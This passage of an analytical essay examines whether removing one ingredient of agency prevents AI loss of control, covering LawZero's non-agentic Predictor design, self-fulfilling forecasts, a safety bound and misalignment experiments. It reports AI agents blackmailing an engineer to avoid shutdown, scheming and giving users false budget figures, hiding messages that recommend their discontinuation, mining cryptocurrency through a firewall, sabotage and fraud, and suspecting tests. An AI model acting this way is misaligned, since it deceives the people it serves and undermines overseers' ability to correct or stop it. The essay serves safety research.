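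The plot with ten officials needed all of them to cooperate, so one refusal could stop it. When any one person is enough, a refusal doesn't stop the others, and adding people raises the risk. If each of 500 users independently has a 1% chance of giving a system a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Interruption also fails if the person has already done their part. An owner who regrets giving an agent a password can change it, but can't take back the emails the agent has sent. Anyone who finds a spore on a public website can paste it into a new chat, even after its author has lost interest.

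## Whether a missing ingredient can return through training

Scaffolds, people and files supply ingredients of agency from outside the model, but training can also produce them inside it. A developer may design a model without goals and then, perhaps without noticing, train goals into it. This is the first point on which the views described so far disagree.

### Goals that nobody specified

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces implicit agency, or goals that no designer specified, to the two main stages of training a language model.

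In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of human text. People write to persuade, to get help or to protect themselves, so a model that predicts their writing well has learned how someone with a goal behaves. Most people don't want to die, and LawZero suggests this may be why some AIs have resisted being shut down.

The second stage typically uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often depends on the answer's effect, such as whether a reader approved of it. Training then favours whatever produces that effect, including flattery.

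LawZero cites an example from outside the laboratory, reported in a December 2025 preprint by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. The company's security department was the first to notice that one of the researchers' AI agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and was using company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The incident is good evidence that an agent can do harmful things its developers didn't intend, but it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. LawZero concedes that studies of such behaviour have tended to find signs of implicit agency without establishing where it came from.

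If a model can acquire goals both by imitating people who have them and by learning to pursue a reward through reinforcement learning, a developer has to address both, because either could still give the model goals without the other.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's design for the Predictor has a separate answer to each source.

To keep the Predictor from imitating people, software labels every record in the training data as either a fact or a "communication act". Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The software records almost everything else as something a certain person or organization said at a certain time. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would start to repeat them, while the Predictor, trained on labelled records, would mainly learn about the people who make such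 claims.

The Predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working before anyone comments on it. Its maker would announce success in 80% of the cases where such a drug works and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. After the announcement, the probability that the drug works is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

This is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining an initial estimate with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor towards the posterior for every question it might receive:

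Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the initial estimate and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. Given these, the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on who is asking or what they hope to hear.

This defence could fail without anyone noticing. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data consists of communication acts, so the Predictor might come to treat "X is true" as meaning "people would say that X is true" and go back to imitating people. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider, whenever someone makes a claim, that the claim's truth may explain why they made it. They expect facts to explain the data more compactly than a separate story for each speaker would, but they say this assumption needs testing. They have specified what the labelling software must achieve but have not yet provided the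 software.

The proposed safeguard against rewarding effects is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause once people use them. This applies to the score, each weight update and the choice of which saved version to keep. Training can still include questions about consequences. It may penalize the Predictor for misjudging whether a drug will work, but it may not reward an answer because patients did better after reading it.

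The mathematical version of this requirement uses symmetry. Imagine a counter at position 0 on a line. It moves one step left or right each turn, and the Predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. If the rules and the past treat left and right alike, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

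b(−z) = −b(z).

A Predictor that steered the counter to +5 would push it right from every position below 5 and left from every position above, which breaks this rule. It could push towards +5 only if it pushed equally hard towards −5 from the other side. The rule would still allow a Predictor that always pushed the counter back to 0. A partly trained Predictor will also make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues impose the symmetry on the training process rather than on every Predictor it produces.

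The proposal allows the observed results of one Predictor's answers to enter the data for a later one as ordinary records, but those results must not influence which Predictors developers select. A company may find this restriction hard to follow. If it drops the versions customers dislike and keeps developing the popular ones, it is selecting Predictors by the results of their answers, even if its training code contains no signal based on those results.

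### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction, like the election forecast mentioned earlier, can influence events even if training never rewards that influence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to predict how the team will do. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

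The player at least wants to be right, but a forecast can steer events even if the forecaster has no such wish. In an example with invented numbers, a bank's customers read an AI's forecast of whether the bank will fail this month.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| no announcement | 4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% |

If a system announced a 40% chance that a bank would fail, frightened customers would withdraw their money and push the chance above 40%. But an announcement of either 5% or 99% would turn out to be correct. A system that announces whichever correct answer it computes first has no preference about whether the bank fails, yet its choice changes the chance of failure by 94 percentage points.

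Training on results would make matters worse. Suppose a developer scores each announced forecast by its squared error at the end of the month. If a forecast q is correct, its average squared error is q × (1 − q), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training would favour announcing 99%, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. King and Mertens (2023), who study self-fulfilling prophecies in automated prediction, point out that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favour. This system would build such a history by announcing forecasts that cause banks to fail.

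Consequence-invariance removes the pressure towards 99%, but it doesn't determine which of the two answers is given. The counterfactual query that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 supposes that the answer has no influence, which leaves 4% as the only answer for the bank.

The counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody uses it, so it can be wrong once people do. In the bank's case the error is small, since 4% is close to 5%, but it can be much larger. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if no forecast appears, but a published forecast of 80% sends so many drivers elsewhere that the chance falls to 30%. The counterfactual answer is still 80%, which is 50 points too high when drivers read it. This matters more as more people rely on the predictor.

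The 2026 design tries to avoid this loss of accuracy. It asks the Predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, and looks for forecasts that remain correct once people have heard them:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" means that the announcement is imposed from outside, not inferred from other evidence. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. It would announce 5% for the bank. This is still steering, but the rule that does it is one that people can read and dispute.

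The design depends on accurate answers about what would follow announcements that are mostly never made, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. After a forecast of a 5% chance that a bank will fail, nobody can check what would have happened to the bank if the AI had announced 99%. Keeping the Predictor ignorant of itself may not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an essay in an online forum, argues that they can arise even if a predictor has only a rough, outside view of what it is.

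### What the safety theorem bounds

Even a well-designed training process might accidentally produce a Predictor with hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the probability of this.

Whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on a chosen harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the event's probability, and the guardrail uses the same measure to check a single action.

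Next, they sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

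After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which the theorem does not prove. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because a serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would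 be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. But the case for a tiny R becomes much weaker if they aren't. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, just as one faulty model could stop three medical distributors at once. An appendix to the 2026 paper similarly allows that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the errors that make them dangerous hardly affect the training loss.

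Researchers can't feasibly measure R directly, because it concerns networks with random weights that happen to predict well, and almost no random network does. They can search for dangerous Predictors with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it.

The broader safety argument also depends on two conditions unrelated to C or R. First, the initial estimate and the data must be neutral, so the records must not have been selected to steer the Predictor. Second, even if the Predictor is perfectly honest, the guardrail must be adequate over the whole period of use. Suppose the guardrail approves 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.1, and the effects add up. The log-odds then rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of 0.1% into about 13%.

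The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if the records contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor may rate a dangerous action as safe. The theorem also leaves out misuse, agentic scaffolds, hostile queries, and groups of Predictors that interact. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described the guarantee as one against an AI doing harm of its own accord because of implicit or uncontrolled goals.

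Ruling out this danger still matters, and the theorem makes the argument for doing so easier to challenge. Someone who doubts that a predictor will stay free of goals can now say which quantity they think is large, and why.

### Whether predicting and acting stay separate

Many critics doubt that the distinction between predicting and acting holds for highly capable systems. Most of the criticism below predates the 2026 theorem, so it addresses the general idea more than the latest design.

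In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one critic objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A program that grades chess moves by quality seems to be a classifier, but it seems to be an agent if someone calls its outputs "moves" and plays them, even though the program itself is unchanged. The critic added that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals.

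Another objection was that a superintelligent system might find several theories that fit all the data but give different answers about everything else. It could choose whichever theory suited it, and people might be unable to tell. In principle, the Bayesian target removes this choice by averaging over the competing theories. In practice, a network only approximates that average, so its errors still leave it some freedom to choose.

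A participant replied to the critic by defending the more modest claim that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over a long time and lets the system interact closely with the world. At one extreme, a developer might train a system for years on a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for language models is several steps down from that, and training that scores only the answers is at the other extreme. The participant accepted that this last kind of training could still produce an agent by accident, or on purpose if the system learned to copy an agent's answers, but saw no reason to think this was equally likely everywhere on the spectrum.

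The critic agreed that agency is a spectrum and that LawZero's proposals push systems away from it, but still expected nearly all of the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of capability. A system that predicts deceptive agents well has to understand deception, and it might apply that understanding to its own situation. It would also know how to get around a guardrail or collude with another AI.

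The participants also disagreed about whether using an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, turns it into an agent. The defender proposed a useful test, which is whether the AI changes its answer when it learns that people plan to respond differently. An agent does, because it chooses its answers to bring about a certain result, while an oracle's answer depends on what is true. Suppose an AI advises a city on where to build a bridge, and the council secretly decides to do the opposite of whatever it recommends. An agent that wanted the northern site and learned of the plan would recommend the southern one. An oracle would recommend the same site as before, and the council would build at the other one.

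The test does not cover self-fulfilling forecasts, as the defender acknowledged. It also provides little reassurance if people act on the answers automatically. Another participant imagined someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs the code without reading it. The oracle passes the test even though the robot may be an agent.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the same forum, makes a similar point about advice: an AI asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The post also argues that observation alone can't reveal what causes what, so an AI that never acts will be a poor scientist. A commenter replied that some assumptions could help, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that such a system would only index what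 people already know. That seems too pessimistic, since the training data would include the results of experiments people have run. But a Predictor that couldn't request new experiments might learn more slowly than one that could.

A Predictor that learns more slowly could also be a safety problem. One participant in the earlier discussion noted that developers may need a certain level of ability, such as enough to cure cancer. If training without rewards takes more computing power to reach that level, the extra training might produce more agency than the method avoids. Bengio told Wiblin that the new approach need not cost more and might even make AI more capable. The theorem doesn't compare the costs of different training methods, so only experiments can settle this.

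The forum critics argue persuasively that a strong predictor will know how agents deceive people. But it can know this without being disposed to deceive, and LawZero's design removes two known reasons training would create that disposition. The disposition could still arise, depending mainly on how rare dangerous Predictors are, which neither side has measured.

The protection also depends on where training starts and whether it continues. The design in the 2026 paper starts from random weights, since a random network has no coherent goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the approach more cheaply by retraining an existing language model on labelled data. But that model may already have implicit goals, so a value of R estimated for random networks would not apply to it.

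The 2026 paper acknowledges that training a finished Predictor on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure that the design excludes. A thief or a competitor could do this deliberately. LawZero itself plans to build an agent by training the Predictor in a modified way, and Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can show that such an agent is safe. The 2026 paper leaves that proof to future work.

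## What experiments show when one factor is removed

The theorem in the 2026 paper is about a system that developers would train in an unusual way, but researchers can already experiment on ordinary models. They give an AI agent a simulated job, such as handling a company's email, and a chance to do something its operators wouldn't want. They run the simulation many times with and without one feature of the situation, then compare how often the agent misbehaves.

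### What each view predicts

Suppose an experiment switches two factors on and off. Factor A is a goal that conflicts with what the operators want, and factor B is a tool that could serve that goal. If misbehaviour needs both, as the conjunctive view holds for takeover, the results should follow an AND pattern:

| AND (invented rates) | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0% | 0% |
| A present | 0% | 60% |

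Removing either factor ends the misbehaviour. But perhaps either factor is enough by itself, for example because an agent with the tool can also do damage by mistake. The results should then follow an OR pattern:

| OR (invented rates) | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0% | 40% |
| A present | 40% | 64% |

If each factor alone makes the agent misbehave 40% of the time, and the two work independently, the agent misbehaves 64% of the time when both are present (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64). Removing one factor lowers the rate to 40%, and removing both lowers it to zero.

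Writers who judge the whole deployed system can accept either pattern. They predict that a goal has much the same effect whether it comes from the model or from a sentence in the prompt.

Real results rarely contain exact zeros, but the calculation for the OR table is still a useful check. If the rate measured with both factors present is far higher than independent factors would produce, much of the misbehaviour requires both.

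### Threats and opportunities

Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment" separated two possible triggers: a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, and a threat to replace the agent. In the best-known scenario, an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models resorted to blackmail when they faced either trigger, and did so even when the replacement would have had the same goals. This resembles the OR pattern, and it suggests that the models weren't just protecting their assigned goal, since a replacement with the same goals would have pursued it too.

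*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes those scenarios as contrived and avoids their sense of emergency. It runs 35 scenarios, set in seven industries, 25 times each on ten models. The two factors are a threat to the agent and an opportunity to do something about it. In one scenario, an office assistant called ARIA learns from company messages that its trial will end on 8 May and that a certain administrator can extend it by 30 days. ARIA can do its routine work and leave the decision alone, or it can pressure the administrator.

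The table gives the share of runs with misbehaviour for six of the models. The last column shows the rate expected with both factors present if they worked independently.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% | 23.9% |
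| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to the OR pattern. Removing either factor alone leaves a misbehaviour rate of about 35%, and misbehaviour becomes rare only when both are removed. For Grok 4.20, removing the threat makes little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to the AND pattern, because its rate with both factors is more than twice what independent factors would produce. The same two factors can combine differently in different models, so a developer can't assume a safeguard that works for one model will work for another.

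Another AI model judged the runs and agreed well, though not perfectly, with a human expert. The larger limitation is that removing "opportunity" only removes information. ARIA doesn't learn that the administrator can extend the trial, but it still has its email account and can write to anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agent had no means to act.

### One setting where several parts mattered

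Other experiments have produced results much closer to the AND pattern. In 2026, researchers looked for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its operators don't share. They built four realistic settings where an agent could try to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals from change, and ran most conditions 100 times.

With ordinary prompts, the agents almost never schemed, even when the incentives were strongest. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. While helping a user with a budget, it found that the cheapest option was to delete the agent itself, and then gave the user false figures.

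The researchers next added passages to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goals. Passages written to provoke scheming raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate in the budget setting from 3% to 91%. Passages from real products, such as the programming tools Cursor and Codex, rarely had much effect, but one from the Comet web browser raised the rate to 59%. Starting from this combination, the researchers changed one thing at a time.

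| Change to the budget setting | Scheming by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| No Comet passage | 3% |
| Replacement instead of deletion | 3% |
| The agent's analysis no longer decides the outcome | 7% |
| No tool for editing files | 7% |
| No tools at all | 63% |

The first four changes each remove nearly all of the scheming, as they would if every part were an input to one AND gate. The last change doesn't fit that pattern. Removing the editing tool lowered the rate to 7%, but removing all the tools raised it to 63%, and in a standard fault tree, removing more events can't bring a failure back. The agent could presumably still misreport the figures in its answer without tools, but this doesn't explain why it seldom did so when only the editing tool was missing.

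The researchers concluded that a robust underlying goal was not driving the behaviour. A system with a stable aim would be expected to look for another way to achieve it when it lost one tool, and wouldn't start scheming again when it lost the rest. Other models reacted differently. Grok 4, for example, schemed less with tools than without them. The drop from 59% to 7% therefore shows how much removing one part can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the part is necessary. A developer who tested only the version without the editing tool would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

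### How the choice of scenario can create a pattern

The researchers chose the Comet passage for further tests because it produced a lot of scheming, and that choice makes the drops harder to interpret. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, explains why. If an experimenter adjusts a scenario until misbehaviour appears and then removes one feature, the rate of misbehaviour will tend to fall even if that feature had no special importance.

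Suppose an experimenter writes 20 versions of a scenario that all include a threat, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 10%. The experimenter runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the highest observed rate. By luck alone, that rate will be about 24% on average. If the experimenter then removes the threat and the new runs show 10%, the threat will seem to have caused more than half of the misbehaviour, although it caused none.

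Repeating the chosen version would expose this kind of luck. It wouldn't reveal whether the experimenter had fitted the wording so closely to one combination of features that almost any change would disrupt the result. An AND pattern in a heavily adjusted scenario may therefore show only that the scenario is fragile. A drop from 59% to 3% is too large to be luck in 100 runs, but it could still reflect this fragility.

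### Twelve factors in 628,653 runs

To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models. They then varied 12 factors independently across 23 models and 11 simulated environments. In one environment, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive sees, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Leaving that message out counts as "unsanctioned behaviour", a broad term for actions that violate norms or people's intentions.

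UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* examines 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they changed what a goal-driven agent would gain or risk by misbehaving. They included a stated goal, a goal conflict and a threat to the agent. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to act against people's wishes. For most models, the strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of the behaviour that the 12 factors could explain. Of the strategic factors, a stated goal and a goal conflict had the largest effects, and each multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5.

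The statistical model adds the factors together on the log-odds scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a starting value for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor. The formula has no term for a combination of factors, so the main analysis doesn't test whether two factors need each other. Järviniemi and colleagues ran one small exploratory test of combinations. It asked whether the chance of success mattered more if the agent had a stated goal, if nobody would review its actions or if it had certain instructions about how to reason. They found nothing significant and did not pursue the question, partly because such effects are hard to measure precisely.

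Even without an interaction term, the formula can produce what looks like an AND pattern. Suppose the starting rate is 1% and each of two factors multiplies the odds by 10. Either factor alone raises the rate to about 9%, but both together raise it to about 50%. Each factor has the same effect on the odds whether or not the other is present, but in percentages each seems to have a large effect only when the other is present.

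The effects the institute measured were much smaller. If the starting rate of misbehaviour is 20% and each factor multiplies the odds by 1.5, one factor raises the rate to about 27% and both raise it to 36%. Removing one of the two would then prevent a quarter of the misbehaviour, which is useful but far less than a safety proposal based on removal needs.

These averages also depend on which environments are included. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out the four most ambiguous ones, the effects of a stated goal and a goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. In one of the four, a manager tells an assistant to send an email opposing a large purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict but often held back when there was one. This looks like an AND pattern in which the conflict is necessary, but the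 models often asked the manager for clarification instead, which may have been a sensible reaction to a tense situation.

If an agent misbehaves because it predicts that this will serve its goal, it should do so less often when the action can't succeed. Acting on such a prediction is close to Carlsmith's condition that planning must drive the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing whether the action would work had only small effects, and took this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. In the budget setting, however, making the agent's analysis less decisive cut scheming from 59% to 7%. The results may differ because the institute's clues about success were more subtle, as its researchers acknowledge. It remains unclear whether removing planning would have prevented much of the misbehaviour in any of these tests.

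### When the prompt supplies a goal

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a goal. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a harmless short task. The experimenters can add a long-term goal, pressure to achieve it, hints about how to do so, and oversight. In one scenario, an agent checks a bank's computer security, and its long-term goal is to make the bank depend on it so that the bank keeps using it.

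| Scheming rate | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 22–32% | 2–8 percentage points higher |
| Long-term goal | 74–81% | little further increase |

The rates with a goal are for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither of the invented tables matches these results. The goal has a large effect with or without pressure, while pressure has little effect in either case. Removing the goal would prevent more than half of the scheming, but a substantial share remains even when every factor is removed.

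The remaining 22–32% is the strongest evidence in these studies against the idea that an agent schemes only if someone gives it a goal. It is weaker than it looks, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had already schemed when given a goal and a light hint. The 22–32% is therefore not the rate for ordinary tasks. This selection could have exaggerated how much scheming remains after a factor is removed, whereas selection in the budget study could have exaggerated the effect of removing one.

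The counting method may also have raised the figure. A run could count as scheming because of the model's written reasoning, even if the model never acted on it. Ruan and colleagues checked their automatic detector against human judgments and found that it missed no scheming. Its accuracy was 83%, and people also judged 83% of the runs it flagged to be scheming. These three results are possible together only if the sample contained no honest run that the detector correctly cleared. The comparison therefore provides little reassurance about false alarms, which matter most when real scheming is rare.

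The effect of the goal also needs caution, because the instructions for writing the scenarios required a long-term goal that conflicted with the short task. An agent that pursued this goal was misbehaving towards the user but also following its prompt. This supports the view that a goal can do damage even if it comes from outside the model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training would give a model such a goal without a prompt.

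Hints had a similar role, because a prompt that suggests a strategy supplies part of the planning. When the hints were detailed rather than light, o1's scheming rate rose from 71% to 98%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose only from 63% to 69%. Detailed hints could therefore make up for much of what o1 lacked.

Implying a goal instead of stating it seems to reduce misaligned behaviour but does not eliminate it. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), the rate was 70.3% when the prompt stated the goal and 44.2% when it only implied one.

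Persistence has been studied less. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) measured how often one agent's harmful goal led a later agent to act on it. Disabling the memory tools cut this from 71% to 11% of runs, and removing the goal from the first agent's prompt stopped it entirely. The effect therefore required the goal but not the memory tools in that experiment.

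### What training contributes

In *AM-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in fewer than 1% of runs even when it faced both a threat and an opportunity. Those two factors are therefore not sufficient. The model must also be disposed to respond to them badly. For the models in that experiment, a better formula would be

misbehaviour = disposition and (threat or opportunity).

Anthropic's work since its 2025 tests shows that developers can change a model's disposition without changing the situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier failures mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. When a test included tools and a dramatic situation, the model tended to continue the story as a fictional AI might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

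The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good reasons for its choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. The tests still included the same goals, threats and tools, so the improvement didn't depend on removing any of them.

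In these tests, giving an AI good values achieved more than many of the removals did. This weakens part of the appeal of the conjunctive view, which was to avoid that harder work. But the effects of instilling good values are less certain to last. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers had trained on scenarios much like that test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in 7% of the *AM-Bench* runs with both factors. This result suggests that a model can learn to pass one kind of test without learning to behave well in others.

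Newer models still fail when researchers search hard enough. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), leading models from several companies sabotaged work or helped with fraud in simulated jobs. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for such cases, and they warn that a model's low failure rate may mean only that they hadn't found the version of a scenario most likely to make it fail.

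### From a false budget to a catastrophe

A falsified budget or a missing message may need different ingredients from a takeover. An agent can falsify a budget in a single step with one short-lived motive, but to take control and keep it, an agent would have to carry out many steps against people trying to stop it. So even if any one ingredient is enough for small misconduct, takeover may still require all of them. And if one scenario requires every ingredient, there may still be other routes to catastrophe that don't.

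Rates of scheming may be low because the models are not inclined to scheme or, more worryingly, because a more capable schemer can see that the opportunity isn't worth the risk. Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues often found this suspicion in the reasoning of Claude 4.5 models but could not establish how it affected the models' behavior. The five models in *SchemeArena* date from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to currently deployed systems.

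The factors in these experiments also correspond only loosely to the ingredients of agency. Deleting a goal from a prompt doesn't remove any goal that training may have put in the weights. The agents in the shutdown and budget scenarios started work at someone's request, so those experiments don't test self-initiation. *Agents of Chaos* had no comparison group without self-initiation.

A direct test would switch goals, planning, persistence and self-initiation on and off independently, which gives 16 combinations. Researchers could do this for the parts a scaffold supplies by changing its prompt, planning loop, memory and timer. To test goals inside the model, they would also have to train otherwise similar models with and without a lasting aim, and check that training had produced the intended difference.

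## How much risk remains after one ingredient is removed

Testing all 16 combinations would give researchers measured rates. Without such rates, nobody can say how much risk would remain after a developer removed one ingredient. A worked example with illustrative probabilities can still show what the answer depends on.

### Four ingredients with four suppliers each

This section assumes that loss of control requires goals, planning, persistence and self-initiation. That requirement is stricter than the lists of Bengio, Aguirre and Carlsmith, and it favours the case for removing an ingredient because it gives a developer four ways to block the same harm. The section also assumes that each ingredient can come from the model, the scaffold, a person or the environment.

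A minimal cut set then contains one supplier for each ingredient. In one such set, a person supplies the goals, the model supplies planning, files in the environment supply persistence, and the scaffold supplies self-initiation. Each of the four ingredients has four possible suppliers, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 minimal cut sets. If a developer removes the model's own goals, three suppliers of goals are left, so 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 sets remain.

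To get from sets to risk, let the model supply any given ingredient with probability 0.5 and each outside supplier with probability 0.2, all independently. An ingredient is missing only if all four suppliers fail to provide it, so it is present with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.744.

The probability that all four ingredients are present is 0.744⁴, or about 31%. If the model has no goals of its own, the probability that goals are present falls to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and the probability that all four ingredients are present falls to 0.488 × 0.744³, or about 20%.

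Removing the ingredient prevents about a third of the risk. The share that remains is 0.488 / 0.744, or 66%. The probabilities of the other three ingredients cancel out, so this share depends only on how often the removed ingredient would have come from somewhere else.

This is a reason to remove an ingredient that is hard to replace, such as good planning. If each outside supplier had only a 0.02 probability of providing it, the risk in the example would start at 22% instead of 31%. Removing the model's goals would then lower the risk to 14%, while removing its planning would lower it to 2.4%. But good planning is also much of what makes a model useful.

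The example so far treats all goals alike, which probably exaggerates the remaining risk. Someone who asks an AI to lower their electricity bill gives it a goal, but not a wish to escape human control. If only goals that set the AI against people count, and each outside supplier provides one with probability 0.02, removing the model's own goals lowers the risk from 22% to 2.4%, the same as for planning. But if almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running, as Bengio and colleagues argue, ordinary goals from users count too, and the remaining risk is higher. Much of the dispute over AI without goals is about how likely outside suppliers are to provide a goal that counts.

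A model without goals does less by itself, so its users may respond by writing goals into the scaffold, the software around the model. If this raised the probability that the scaffold supplies goals from 0.2 to 0.5, removing the model's own goals would lower the risk in the original example only from 31% to 28%.

### When one scaffold supplies several ingredients

Scaffolds tend to supply several ingredients together, as the shop owner's did with planning, persistence and self-initiation. If these three came from separate pieces of software, each independently present with probability 0.2, the probability of having all three would be 0.2³ = 0.008. If a single scaffold supplies all three and is present with probability 0.2, the combination is 25 times as likely.

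If the scaffold also writes a goal into every prompt, it supplies all four ingredients at once. The table compares this case with the original example.

| Removed from the model | Risk if all suppliers are independent | Risk if the scaffold supplies all four or none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 37% |
| Goals | 20% | 29% |
| All four ingredients | 6% | 21% |

A model that contributes no ingredient of agency lowers the risk to 6% when the suppliers are independent. With the shared scaffold, no change to the model can lower the risk below 20%, because the scaffold alone creates that much risk.

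The number of minimal cut sets (routes to loss of control) falls from 256 to 82, even though the risk is higher. The scaffold alone is now one set, and the other three suppliers can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways. An analyst therefore can't judge a safeguard by how many routes it closes.

A shared supplier is also a single place to intervene. Keeping the scaffold out of use would lower the risk from 37% to 21%, about as much as removing all four ingredients from the model. Blocking its use would be easier if a company ran the scaffold as a service than if anyone could download it, as they can with OpenClaw.

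### From one deployment to a thousand

A system with all four ingredients doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. It also needs capability and affordances, and its goals have to bring it into conflict with people. If about one in 300 systems with all four ingredients ended in loss of control, the chance for a single deployment in the original example would be about 0.001. Across 1,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one loss of control would be

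1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

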